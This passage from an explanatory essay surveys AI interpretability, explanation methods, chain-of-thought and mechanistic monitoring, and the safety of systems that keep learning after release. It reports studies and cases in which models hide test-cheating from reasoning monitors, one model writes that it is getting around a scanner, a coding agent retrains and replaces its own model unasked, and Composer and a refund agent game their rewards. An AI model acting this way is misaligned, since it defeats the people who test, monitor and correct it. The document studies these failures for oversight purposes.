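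The same study tested whether readability helps correct unfairness. With one cut-off for everybody, the glass-box model found 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women. Editing its curves reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to about 1, with slightly more false alarms. But setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and it worked for an opaque model too. The visible curves also helped explain the gap by showing that sex affected the score partly through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. This is why deleting sex from the model still left a gap of about 4 points.

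Other comparisons mostly agree for tabular data, meaning data that fit in a spreadsheet. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven glass-box models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but by a limited margin.

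Interpretable models can perform much worse than opaque ones on particular data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. On one dataset, an opaque model, XGBoost, scored 0.942, while a neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.878, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression 0.476. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests one reason for such gaps. Models that add up separate effects do badly when the outcome depends on many factors in combination, because no single curve shows the combination.

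Designers can't easily tell in advance whether a readable model will be accurate enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. A few methods usually performed best at predicting a number. No method led consistently at sorting cases into two classes, such as granting or refusing a loan, and the measurable features of a dataset didn't predict which method would do best. Models that aim for very short rules also took much longer to train. A bank should therefore try several readable models on its own data. If it hasn't tried any, it has little basis for telling a refused applicant that accuracy required an opaque one.

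*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) maintains that researchers have made image models much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on demanding benchmarks. But Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. A model that compares part of a mammogram with stored examples lets a radiologist see which ones it rated as similar, but she may still not know which aspect of the resemblance mattered.

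### Explanations produced afterwards

A designer who keeps an opaque model can add a second method to explain its outputs. According to Boris Babic and colleagues, as reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the second method finds a readable function that closely approximates the opaque model's outputs, but the opaque model still makes the predictions.

Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a user can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10%. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may use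 only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

Heat maps have a different fault. They show which parts of an image influenced a model, but not how the model used them. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other that it is a flute, and they look almost identical. The regions that the mammogram reader marks have the same limitation.

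*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can still improve users' working knowledge of a system, help clinicians justify their decisions, and improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. Experiments testing for these benefits have had mixed results.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly. Seeing a sound model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Predictions from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3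 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps could have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they did little to protect the clinicians from it.

Even a fully readable model may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output, so they passed Selbst and Barocas's minimum test. But they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes about unusual flats, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

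Kroll (2018) also warns, in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, that a system explains its wrong answers as readily as its right ones, and that people already tend to believe machines. A designer should therefore treat an explanation as a safety feature only if tests with planted errors show that it helps users catch more of them. An explanation that fails this test may still help an applicant understand why she was refused, but that purpose needs its own test.

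### Tested reliability in place of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London thinks careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation when knowledge of causes is this patchy. He calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models miss diseases that an opaque one would find.

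London argues that hospitals should use even an accurate system only for the specific tasks on which it has been tested, and should keep checking it as conditions change.

A much-discussed pneumonia model shows where London and his opponents disagree. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The data were right, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. London argues that the model accurately predicted who would die under existing care, while its users wanted to know who could safely go without that care, so it should be tested on the decision it will inform. He is right, but someone first has to notice that these questions differ. A readable model makes this easier, since a doctor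 who sees asthma lowering the predicted risk will ask why.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge of lethal prejudice by looking at how clinicians use a tool. Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and a system cannot save patients if clinicians ignore or misread it. This gives designers a practical reason to accept some loss of accuracy. The argument depends on how clinicians actually behave, so a trial that measures patients' outcomes can show whether it applies to a given product. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

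The mammogram reader has had such a trial, called MASAI. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

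The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, but doesn't show whether it is better.

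This strongly supports London's position, because women benefited without anyone having to explain the scores. But the trial tested the software and radiologists working together, so it can't justify letting the software decide alone. Its average results don't show whether the software does badly on some rare kind of tumour, or how it would perform in a country with different equipment and patients. The trial also can't show whether radiologists will still read scans well after ten years of relying on the scores, which was Bainbridge's worry about plant operators. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A woman whose cancer the software scored as low-risk also can't learn from the trial why it gave that score.

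### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll thinks the debate pays too much attention to a system's internal mechanism. People build every system for a purpose and decide when it is good enough to use. Others can always ask them what the purpose was, which alternatives they considered and what evidence satisfied them. If they have no answer, Kroll calls this malpractice rather than a mysterious property of the technology.

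On this account, people can understand a system without tracing its calculations, either by studying its goals, specifications and design history or by measuring its inputs, outputs and outcomes. ProPublica's investigation shows the value of the second approach. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. That finding holds even if, as Rudin argues, ProPublica was wrong about how COMPAS produced its ratings.

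Kroll also gives an example in which accuracy is not enough. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up for the interview, so the model would fail a proper review however well it scored on past data.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) supports this view with an argument from law and economics. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on others' behalf but has interests of their own and information the others lack. An organisation that says its algorithm is too complex to explain may be avoiding accountability, and it could often still disclose the system's objectives or training data. The paper therefore advises against taking such claims at face value.

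That is good advice for a hospital or a regulator, who can demand test results and design documents, but it helps the refused applicant less. She may learn that the bank chose its model carefully and that the model treats people like her fairly on average, and still not know whether it got her income wrong. Kroll is sceptical of an individual right to explanation because explaining single decisions doesn't reveal unfairness between groups. But checking group results doesn't correct individual mistakes, so a lender needs to do both.

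Kroll's account also fits language models less well than the products he had in mind. The mammogram reader has one task that a specification can describe. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text and discover many of their abilities only afterwards, so the design documents leave much of their behaviour unexplained.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

The server agent can't switch to a readable model, because no short set of rules can interpret logs, plan a repair and write to an engineer. A partial substitute is to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many language models now write in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a second model can check it for signs of trouble.

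In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps to catch cheating on programming tasks. Some models had learned to cheat, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating in one set of cases, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore have to be careful about what they penalise during training.

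A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Much newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but a company can repeat the test on whichever model it uses.

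By 2026, models' written reasoning was still exposing misbehaviour. For example, OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was getting around the scanner. A statement like that is strong evidence of a problem, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

Asking a model to explain itself afterwards is even less reliable. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that a language model has no insight into its own machinery. The argument is philosophical, but Anthropic describes an example consistent with it in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the answer's rough size while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

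Crooked Timber also predicts that language models will make organisations harder to understand, because they replace steps that people could inspect. A bank that used to check an applicant's income by following a written procedure might now have a model summarise her documents. Each summary is easy to read, but an auditor can no longer trace how the bank arrived at her income.

### Looking inside a language model

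Anthropic discovered Claude's method of addition by inspecting the network itself. This kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify what the parts of a network respond to and how they combine to produce an output. Unlike written reasoning, it could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

For years researchers generally assumed that individual neurons, the small units of a network, mix unrelated concepts. They therefore trained additional tools to separate the concepts, but then had to understand another model as well. Two results from autumn 2026 suggest that the neurons may be simpler than researchers assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted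 separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* finds that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Knowing what most neurons do isn't enough to explain why a model recommended a restart, just as a list of every employee's job doesn't explain why a company made a particular decision. In the 2025 tracing work, researchers needed a few hours to make sense of what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only part of the computation. The server agent may read thousands of lines of logs before it proposes anything. Developers can use these tools to investigate a suspicious pattern, but the analysis takes too long to help an engineer decide whether to approve a repair at 3:47 a.m.

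A reviewer gets more from evidence that she can check without trusting the model. Each claim in the agent's proposal should link to its source, such as the monitoring chart or the record of an earlier incident, so that she can catch a false statement in seconds. If she can't check the claims this way, the designer can still limit what the agent can affect, which protects customers whether or not anyone understands the model.

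## Deciding whether a system may keep learning after release

The Swedish screening trial can substitute for an explanation of how the mammogram-reading software works only while clinics use the version tested in the trial. If a system learns after release, how much assurance its earlier testing still provides depends on what may change, how often, and whether anyone tests the changed system before people rely on it.

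### Four ways to handle change

The options run from a system that never changes to one that rewrites its own network while people use it.

| Option | What changes | Example | What earlier tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | One fixed version of the mammogram reader | The whole system, while conditions stay similar |
| Retrained and retested at intervals | The weights, at each release | A new version of the reader every year | Each version until the next one |
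| Frozen weights with a growing memory | Stored notes or instructions | The server agent | The model with the notes it had during the test |
| Weights that change in use | The network itself | A reader that adjusts itself in each hospital | The system as it was on the day of the test |

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use a similar scale in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, with an extra level for systems that adapt only within a session. A chatbot that picks up a user's tone and loses it when the conversation ends belongs at this level.

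The order is only rough, because a bad note that loads in every session can change behaviour more than a tiny adjustment to the weights. But notes are easier to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, adds a privacy concern, because outsiders have extracted memorised text from trained models. It recommends putting new information in memory first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights.

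Developers of the leading general-purpose models have so far taken the safer course of not letting them keep learning after release. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, December 2025) reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) still described AI agents as running on models whose weights are fixed at release and seldom updated afterwards. Some narrower products do retrain on their users' activity, including a programming model that gets new weights several times a day.

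A frozen system stays frozen only if nothing inside it can replace its weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that was told to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained and replaced the model that both it and the application ran on, although nobody had asked it to.

### What freezing costs

A frozen system can perform worse over time because the world around it changes. Davis, Lasko and colleagues measured this in US veterans' hospitals (*Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, 2017). They built seven models to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital, then checked the predictions against nine later years of admissions. All seven still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

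A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to see first would hardly have noticed the drift, but one that treated everybody above a fixed level of predicted risk would have treated more and more patients unnecessarily. In this case, the regression models drifted further than the neural network, even though they are easier to read.

A frozen model with no memory of past feedback will also keep making the same mistakes, however many times people correct it. *Learning on the Job* paired a frozen model with a memory of short lessons drawn from feedback on earlier tasks. With corrections to learn from, one model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

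### Why networks forget

A system that learns needs both plasticity (the ability to learn new things) and stability (the ability to keep what it already knows). More of one usually means less of the other, which researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. The dilemma is severe in neural networks because they store everything in the same weights. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and retrains its mammogram-reading system only on images from that machine. The retraining adjusts the weights to fit only the new images, so accuracy on the old ones can collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason current language models are largely static.

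One remedy adds a penalty for moving the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks:

*quantity to minimise = error on new examples + λ × movement of important weights*

The developer chooses λ. At zero, nothing limits forgetting, and at a very high value the network can hardly learn. A second remedy mixes stored old examples into the new training. A third trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to *Learning through Discernment* (2026), training such add-ons causes less forgetting than full retraining but also less learning. All three remedies let the developer choose a balance between learning and forgetting, but none eliminates the trade-off.

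Methods designed to limit forgetting can be worth a lot of money. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Older configurations stayed in production while new ones arrived, and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. The methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining or a separate model for each configuration. This result favors them over other ways of learning from new data, but it doesn't show how much Bosch would have lost by leaving a model frozen.

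A network can also lose its safe behavior through further training. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training adjusts the same weights that produce these refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 harmless examples of following instructions. Before this training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time with Qwen-2.5-7B and 3.2% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. After training on randomly selected examples, the rates rose to 12.7% and 9.8%.

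Some examples did much more damage than others. The researchers measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on it changes the model's weights. Examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of attacks to 18.4% and 15.1%, while those near the middle raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%. In a further comparison, examples with the smallest gradients were safer still, but the models did slightly worse at the tasks they were being trained on. Developers can therefore reduce the harm by choosing training examples carefully, even when all of them look harmless.

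### What an update does to earlier evidence

A simple calculation shows how quickly updates can use up evidence. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but after 100 it can claim only that it is below about 3%.

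Suppose the company tests its server agent 100 times a day and the agent updates itself every night. If each update restarts the count, the bound never falls below 3%, even after a year and 36,500 clean runs. With a frozen agent, the same runs would have lowered the bound to about 0.008%. The company could instead update once a month, testing the next version 100 times a day while the current one stays in service. After 30 days, 3,000 clean runs would lower the bound to 0.1%, but anything useful the agent learns may not help anyone for a month.

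The amount of testing grows with the number of copies that learn separately. If a thousand customers' agents each keep their own notes, and each agent needs 3,000 test runs, the total is three million. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testing after each step of learning is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and to individual users.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hundred replays of nearly the same memory fault reveal little about how the system handles network faults, so a record without failures can be much weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

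Starting again from zero is the strictest rule, and it is often too strict. Old evidence carries over fully if the change can't affect the behaviour that the tests covered, as when a manufacturer alters a menu and leaves the algorithm alone. It can carry over partly if someone runs the old and new versions on the same cases. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two act differently, so:

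*new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases where the versions differ*

If 3,000 clean runs show that the old version's failure rate is below 0.1%, and 3,000 comparisons find no difference between the versions, the new version's rate is below about 0.2%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both together hold with at least 90%. The comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a clinic could compare two versions of the mammogram reader on last month's images before finding out which women had cancer. The method suits language-model agents less well, since the same version may act differently on two runs. It also doesn't work for an update that is supposed to change a lot.

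*In-Cell Learning* (2026) looks for a technical way to keep existing evidence about a model valid as it learns. It calls "loss of certification" the main drawback of learning in use, because a released model's test reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file. The method restricts weight updates so that the released file never changes. Those documents may then still refer to the right file, but an update that teaches a model something also changes what the model does, so tests of its behaviour still need repeating.

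### Agents that learn from their own work

Two sets of experiments show that learning can weaken safety even when nobody attacks the system. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. They examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

Models that retrained on tasks they had set themselves became less safe in every case, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that operated a computer no longer tended to refuse harmful instructions or avoid phishing sites.

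Memory alone could do similar damage. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B completed three rounds of work on a standard set of software repairs and stored the strategies it learned. Before those rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another test, a simulated customer-service agent learned from its users' ratings for 100 rounds. It seemed stable until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds please people. A monthly average might have hidden the collapse, and good results over 50 rounds did not predict it.

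An automatic search for a workflow that would improve an agent's performance on programming problems arrived at a harmless-looking one in which the agent makes three attempts and picks the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

The results on tools are weaker evidence about learning. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average, and even the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of outside programs with hidden malicious code. These are serious failures, but the second figure measures how well a model spots bad code on a single occasion, and a frozen agent may do just as badly. Shao and colleagues also wrote some of the memories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so a company can't use their rates to predict how often its own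 agent will go wrong.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by filling agents' memories only with experience of harmless tasks, such as ordinary work on websites. They kept the weights of all seven models fixed, then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many the agents carried out. For five of the models, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether longer text alone made the agents carry out more harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

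| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the memories was responsible. In simulated household tasks, memory raised the same five models' rates by 2.6 to 8.9 percentage points. The decline didn't reverse in longer tests of more than 800 steps. Newer models have replaced most of these, and another AI model did the scoring, but the effect was in the same direction for every model in both settings.

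Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the content of the memories. Records of completed tasks describe how to act but rarely when to refrain. In a household, a remembered procedure for lighting something is harmless until the agent is asked to start a fire. Some earlier responses had been safe only because the agent failed to complete the task. In 38.9% of the household cases where memory turned a safe response by Claude-4.5-Sonnet into an unsafe one, the memory had mainly fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing the task.

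Adding memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful actions, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Experience doesn't always make agents less safe. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven models on 400 threats after different numbers of ordinary tasks and found that they were least safe at the start of a conversation. Those tasks came earlier in the same session, though, while Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved condensed lessons from past tasks. The content and form of an agent's memory seem to matter more than how much it has done, so designers have to test an agent with the kind of memory it will have in use.

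For the server agent, this is a reason to examine closely a memory that records "steps that worked". The memory could also record when an engineer refused a repair and why. The agent's overview file is a particular risk because it loads in every session. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) notes that a lesson available everywhere also affects kinds of task that haven't come up yet. It describes a gate that replays earlier kinds of task before accepting a new lesson. Such a gate would accept a lesson about memory faults only if replaying network faults showed that the lesson didn't make the agent worse at handling them.

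### A model retrained every five hours

Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its commercial model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects responses to the model, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

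Composer is still retrained at intervals, since each version stays fixed until the next passes its tests. But the intervals are so short that the case for releasing each version depends almost entirely on those tests. To support a failure rate below 0.1% for every release without relying on earlier evidence, Cursor would need 3,000 test runs without a failure every five hours, or about 14,400 a day. Automated tests of code might manage that, but a hospital could not, because it has to wait months to learn whether a woman had cancer.

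The model also learned to raise its rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

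Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, where customers complain, than in a simulation. This is plausible when the cheating harms customers, but the refund agent delighted its customers at the company's expense. A designer who trains on user satisfaction therefore needs a separate measure of harm to everyone else.

### The dispute over continual learning

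Researchers call learning that goes on during use "continual learning", and in 2026 they debated whether it makes AI more or less safe. *Position* (2026) defends it for systems that learn from rewards. It argues that fixed systems are not the safe choice because, as conditions change, they either "degrade unsafely" or need people to step in, which has its own risks. It adds that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without a complete retraining. The kidney models support the first half of this argument. But it is mainly a case against leaving a system unattended for years. A company that retrains its system at intervals also adapts it, and the human step that *Position* counts as a risk gives someone a chance to test the new version.

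The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a system could drift without an attacker. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses a request and the user replies that she is a security professional, which is usually true. If the assistant learns from satisfied users, it learns to give way, and after thousands of such exchanges it refuses much less. The refund agent went wrong in a similar way. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because an assistant that learns from everything could also learn to pass the tests.

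*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that updates will be most dangerous when they are both unlimited and unreadable. Before release, a developer can choose training data that encourage good behaviour, but after release the system learns from its work, and some jobs reward bad habits, much as billing by the hour can tempt people to be less honest about their time. An agent may also store conclusions about its own goals, which a model without memory would lose at the end of the session. If many agents share a memory, one agent's conclusion can spread to the rest.

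The same essay describes three benefits for alignment: supervisors can also monitor memories written in plain language, developers could correct misbehaviour soon after it appears, and an agent that remembers what it did could give a better account of it, provided it is honest. The first two benefits are real for a system like the server agent, whose engineers can read a bad lesson and delete it the same day, but they are smaller when the learning is in the weights. The third depends on self-reports, which have proved unreliable in models without lasting memory.

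Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators run copies of a system through long stretches of simulated use, pause the learning at intervals to measure behaviour, and use the results to predict how a deployed copy will change. They give two reasons this might fail. Tiny differences in experience could grow until prediction becomes impossible, as with long-range weather forecasts. Or a system could have several stable patterns of behaviour, and a rare sequence of events could move it from a good one into a bad one that no simulation reached. The refund agent's sudden collapse at least resembles the second problem. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is in real systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues advise developers to prefer forms of learning that are easier to predict, and to build in a way to pause or reverse the learning.

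On the present evidence, it is hard to justify letting a general-purpose agent's weights change in use without a test before each release. Memory offers much of the benefit of changing the weights and is easier to inspect and undo. But memory still isn't safe by default, since all of Zhao and colleagues' results came from agents whose weights never changed.

### Planned changes to medical devices

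American medical-device law offers a working compromise between freezing a product and letting it drift. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, asks for three things:

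- a description of the planned changes that is specific enough to verify;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the standards a new version must meet, and how the update reaches users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and in combination.

The manufacturer of software that reads mammograms could plan to retrain it for a new brand of X-ray machine. The protocol might require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms, on images not used to develop either version. The new version might have to meet this standard both on average and for women with dense breast tissue. If it failed, the manufacturer would keep the old version in use. A version that predicted a woman's risk of cancer over the next five years would be outside the plan, because it would change the device's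 purpose.

The regulator thus reviews the method of change once, but each update still needs its own evidence. Like the EU's exemption for planned changes, this favours changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test before release. The FDA's guidance doesn't rule out automatic updates, or updates that differ between hospitals, but a manufacturer has to explain how it will control them, which gets harder as the copies become less alike. For devices that learn in use, Vokinger and colleagues, whom Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, want monitoring after approval and standard tests during learning.

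A plan also depends on good tests. If a manufacturer checks version after version against the same stored images, it will gradually select versions that happen to suit those images, so it needs a supply of new images. The tests also need to be large enough, since a hundred results without a failure do not rule out a 3% failure rate.

A company could write a similar plan for its server agent, although the FDA doesn't regulate servers. The plan can't list every lesson in advance, but it can state what a lesson may affect. For example, a lesson might be allowed to suggest a diagnosis or repair, but never to change the agent's permissions or run mode. The company would hold new lessons in a queue until the agent, with those lessons loaded, had replayed past incidents and requests it should refuse. It would also save a dated copy of the agent's memory before each update and log which incident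 produced each lesson. If an engineer discovers in May that January's restart only hid a slow leak, she can delete the lesson drawn from that restart and trace the later ones that the agent built on it.

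## Working out what happens when the properties combine

A safeguard against one property often works only while another property stays low. A clinic can use a mammogram reader that nobody fully understands because a trial has tested it, but that evidence weakens if the software keeps learning. A company can let its server agent learn from incidents if engineers read the new notes and approve each repair, but in Autonomous mode nobody approves the repairs. A designer who considers the properties one at a time can therefore build a system that nobody controls, even after finding a good answer for each property.

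### Inscrutability with autonomy: an error becomes an action

Nathan Gabriel Wood and Andrew Rebera give an example of this pair in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Security services use an opaque system to identify threats, and it flags an unarmed person. Someone reviews the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the same system is part of an autonomous weapon that fires at whatever it identifies as a threat, the same mistake may kill someone, and nobody can stop the weapon if it is out of communication range.

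Combining inscrutability with autonomy removes two safeguards. People who can't foresee an inscrutable system's mistakes don't know which restrictions to set before they use it. They could normally catch a mistake before anyone acted on it, but an autonomous system acts without waiting for them to check. Wood and Rebera want the trained judgement of those who deploy such systems to make up for some of this loss.

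The value of the pause depends on how easily a person can spot the error. A missing weapon is obvious on video. But in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people approved most of the dangerous commands, so removing the human check would have reduced protection only slightly. A designer can plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

Taking one action away from an autonomous system can also be dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Wheeler's *Autonomy*, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber's engineers had disabled emergency braking because false alarms might have made the car behave erratically.

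The engineers couldn't rule out false alarms, so they left emergency braking to the safety driver. The driver had a few seconds at most to notice the woman, realize that the car wasn't going to stop, and brake.

### Learning with inscrutability: change that nobody can read

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), compares rule-based systems with neural networks. Developers can open a rule-based system's database, read what it has learned and correct it. They can only test a neural network on examples and observe its outputs, so they cannot see what information it holds or, more importantly for Matthias, what it lacks. An engineer can search the server agent's notes for "backup" and find that it has no lesson about backups, but cannot search a network's weights this way. If the network also changes in use, the test results go out of date.

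Inscrutability also makes corrections hard to verify. Wheeler describes a network that had learned to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures. When researchers altered a few pixels in some of the car pictures, too slightly for a person to notice, the network no longer classified them as cars. Developers can add altered pictures to the training data, but Wheeler suspects the problem will reappear somewhere else.

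*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, by Grote, Parker and Crowston, gives the example of Google's image-recognition software, which labelled black people as gorillas. Google reportedly fixed this by blocking the label. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers had been unable to find a better solution or hadn't put enough resources into looking for one. Blocking the label stopped the insult but didn't show that the network had become any better at recognising people.

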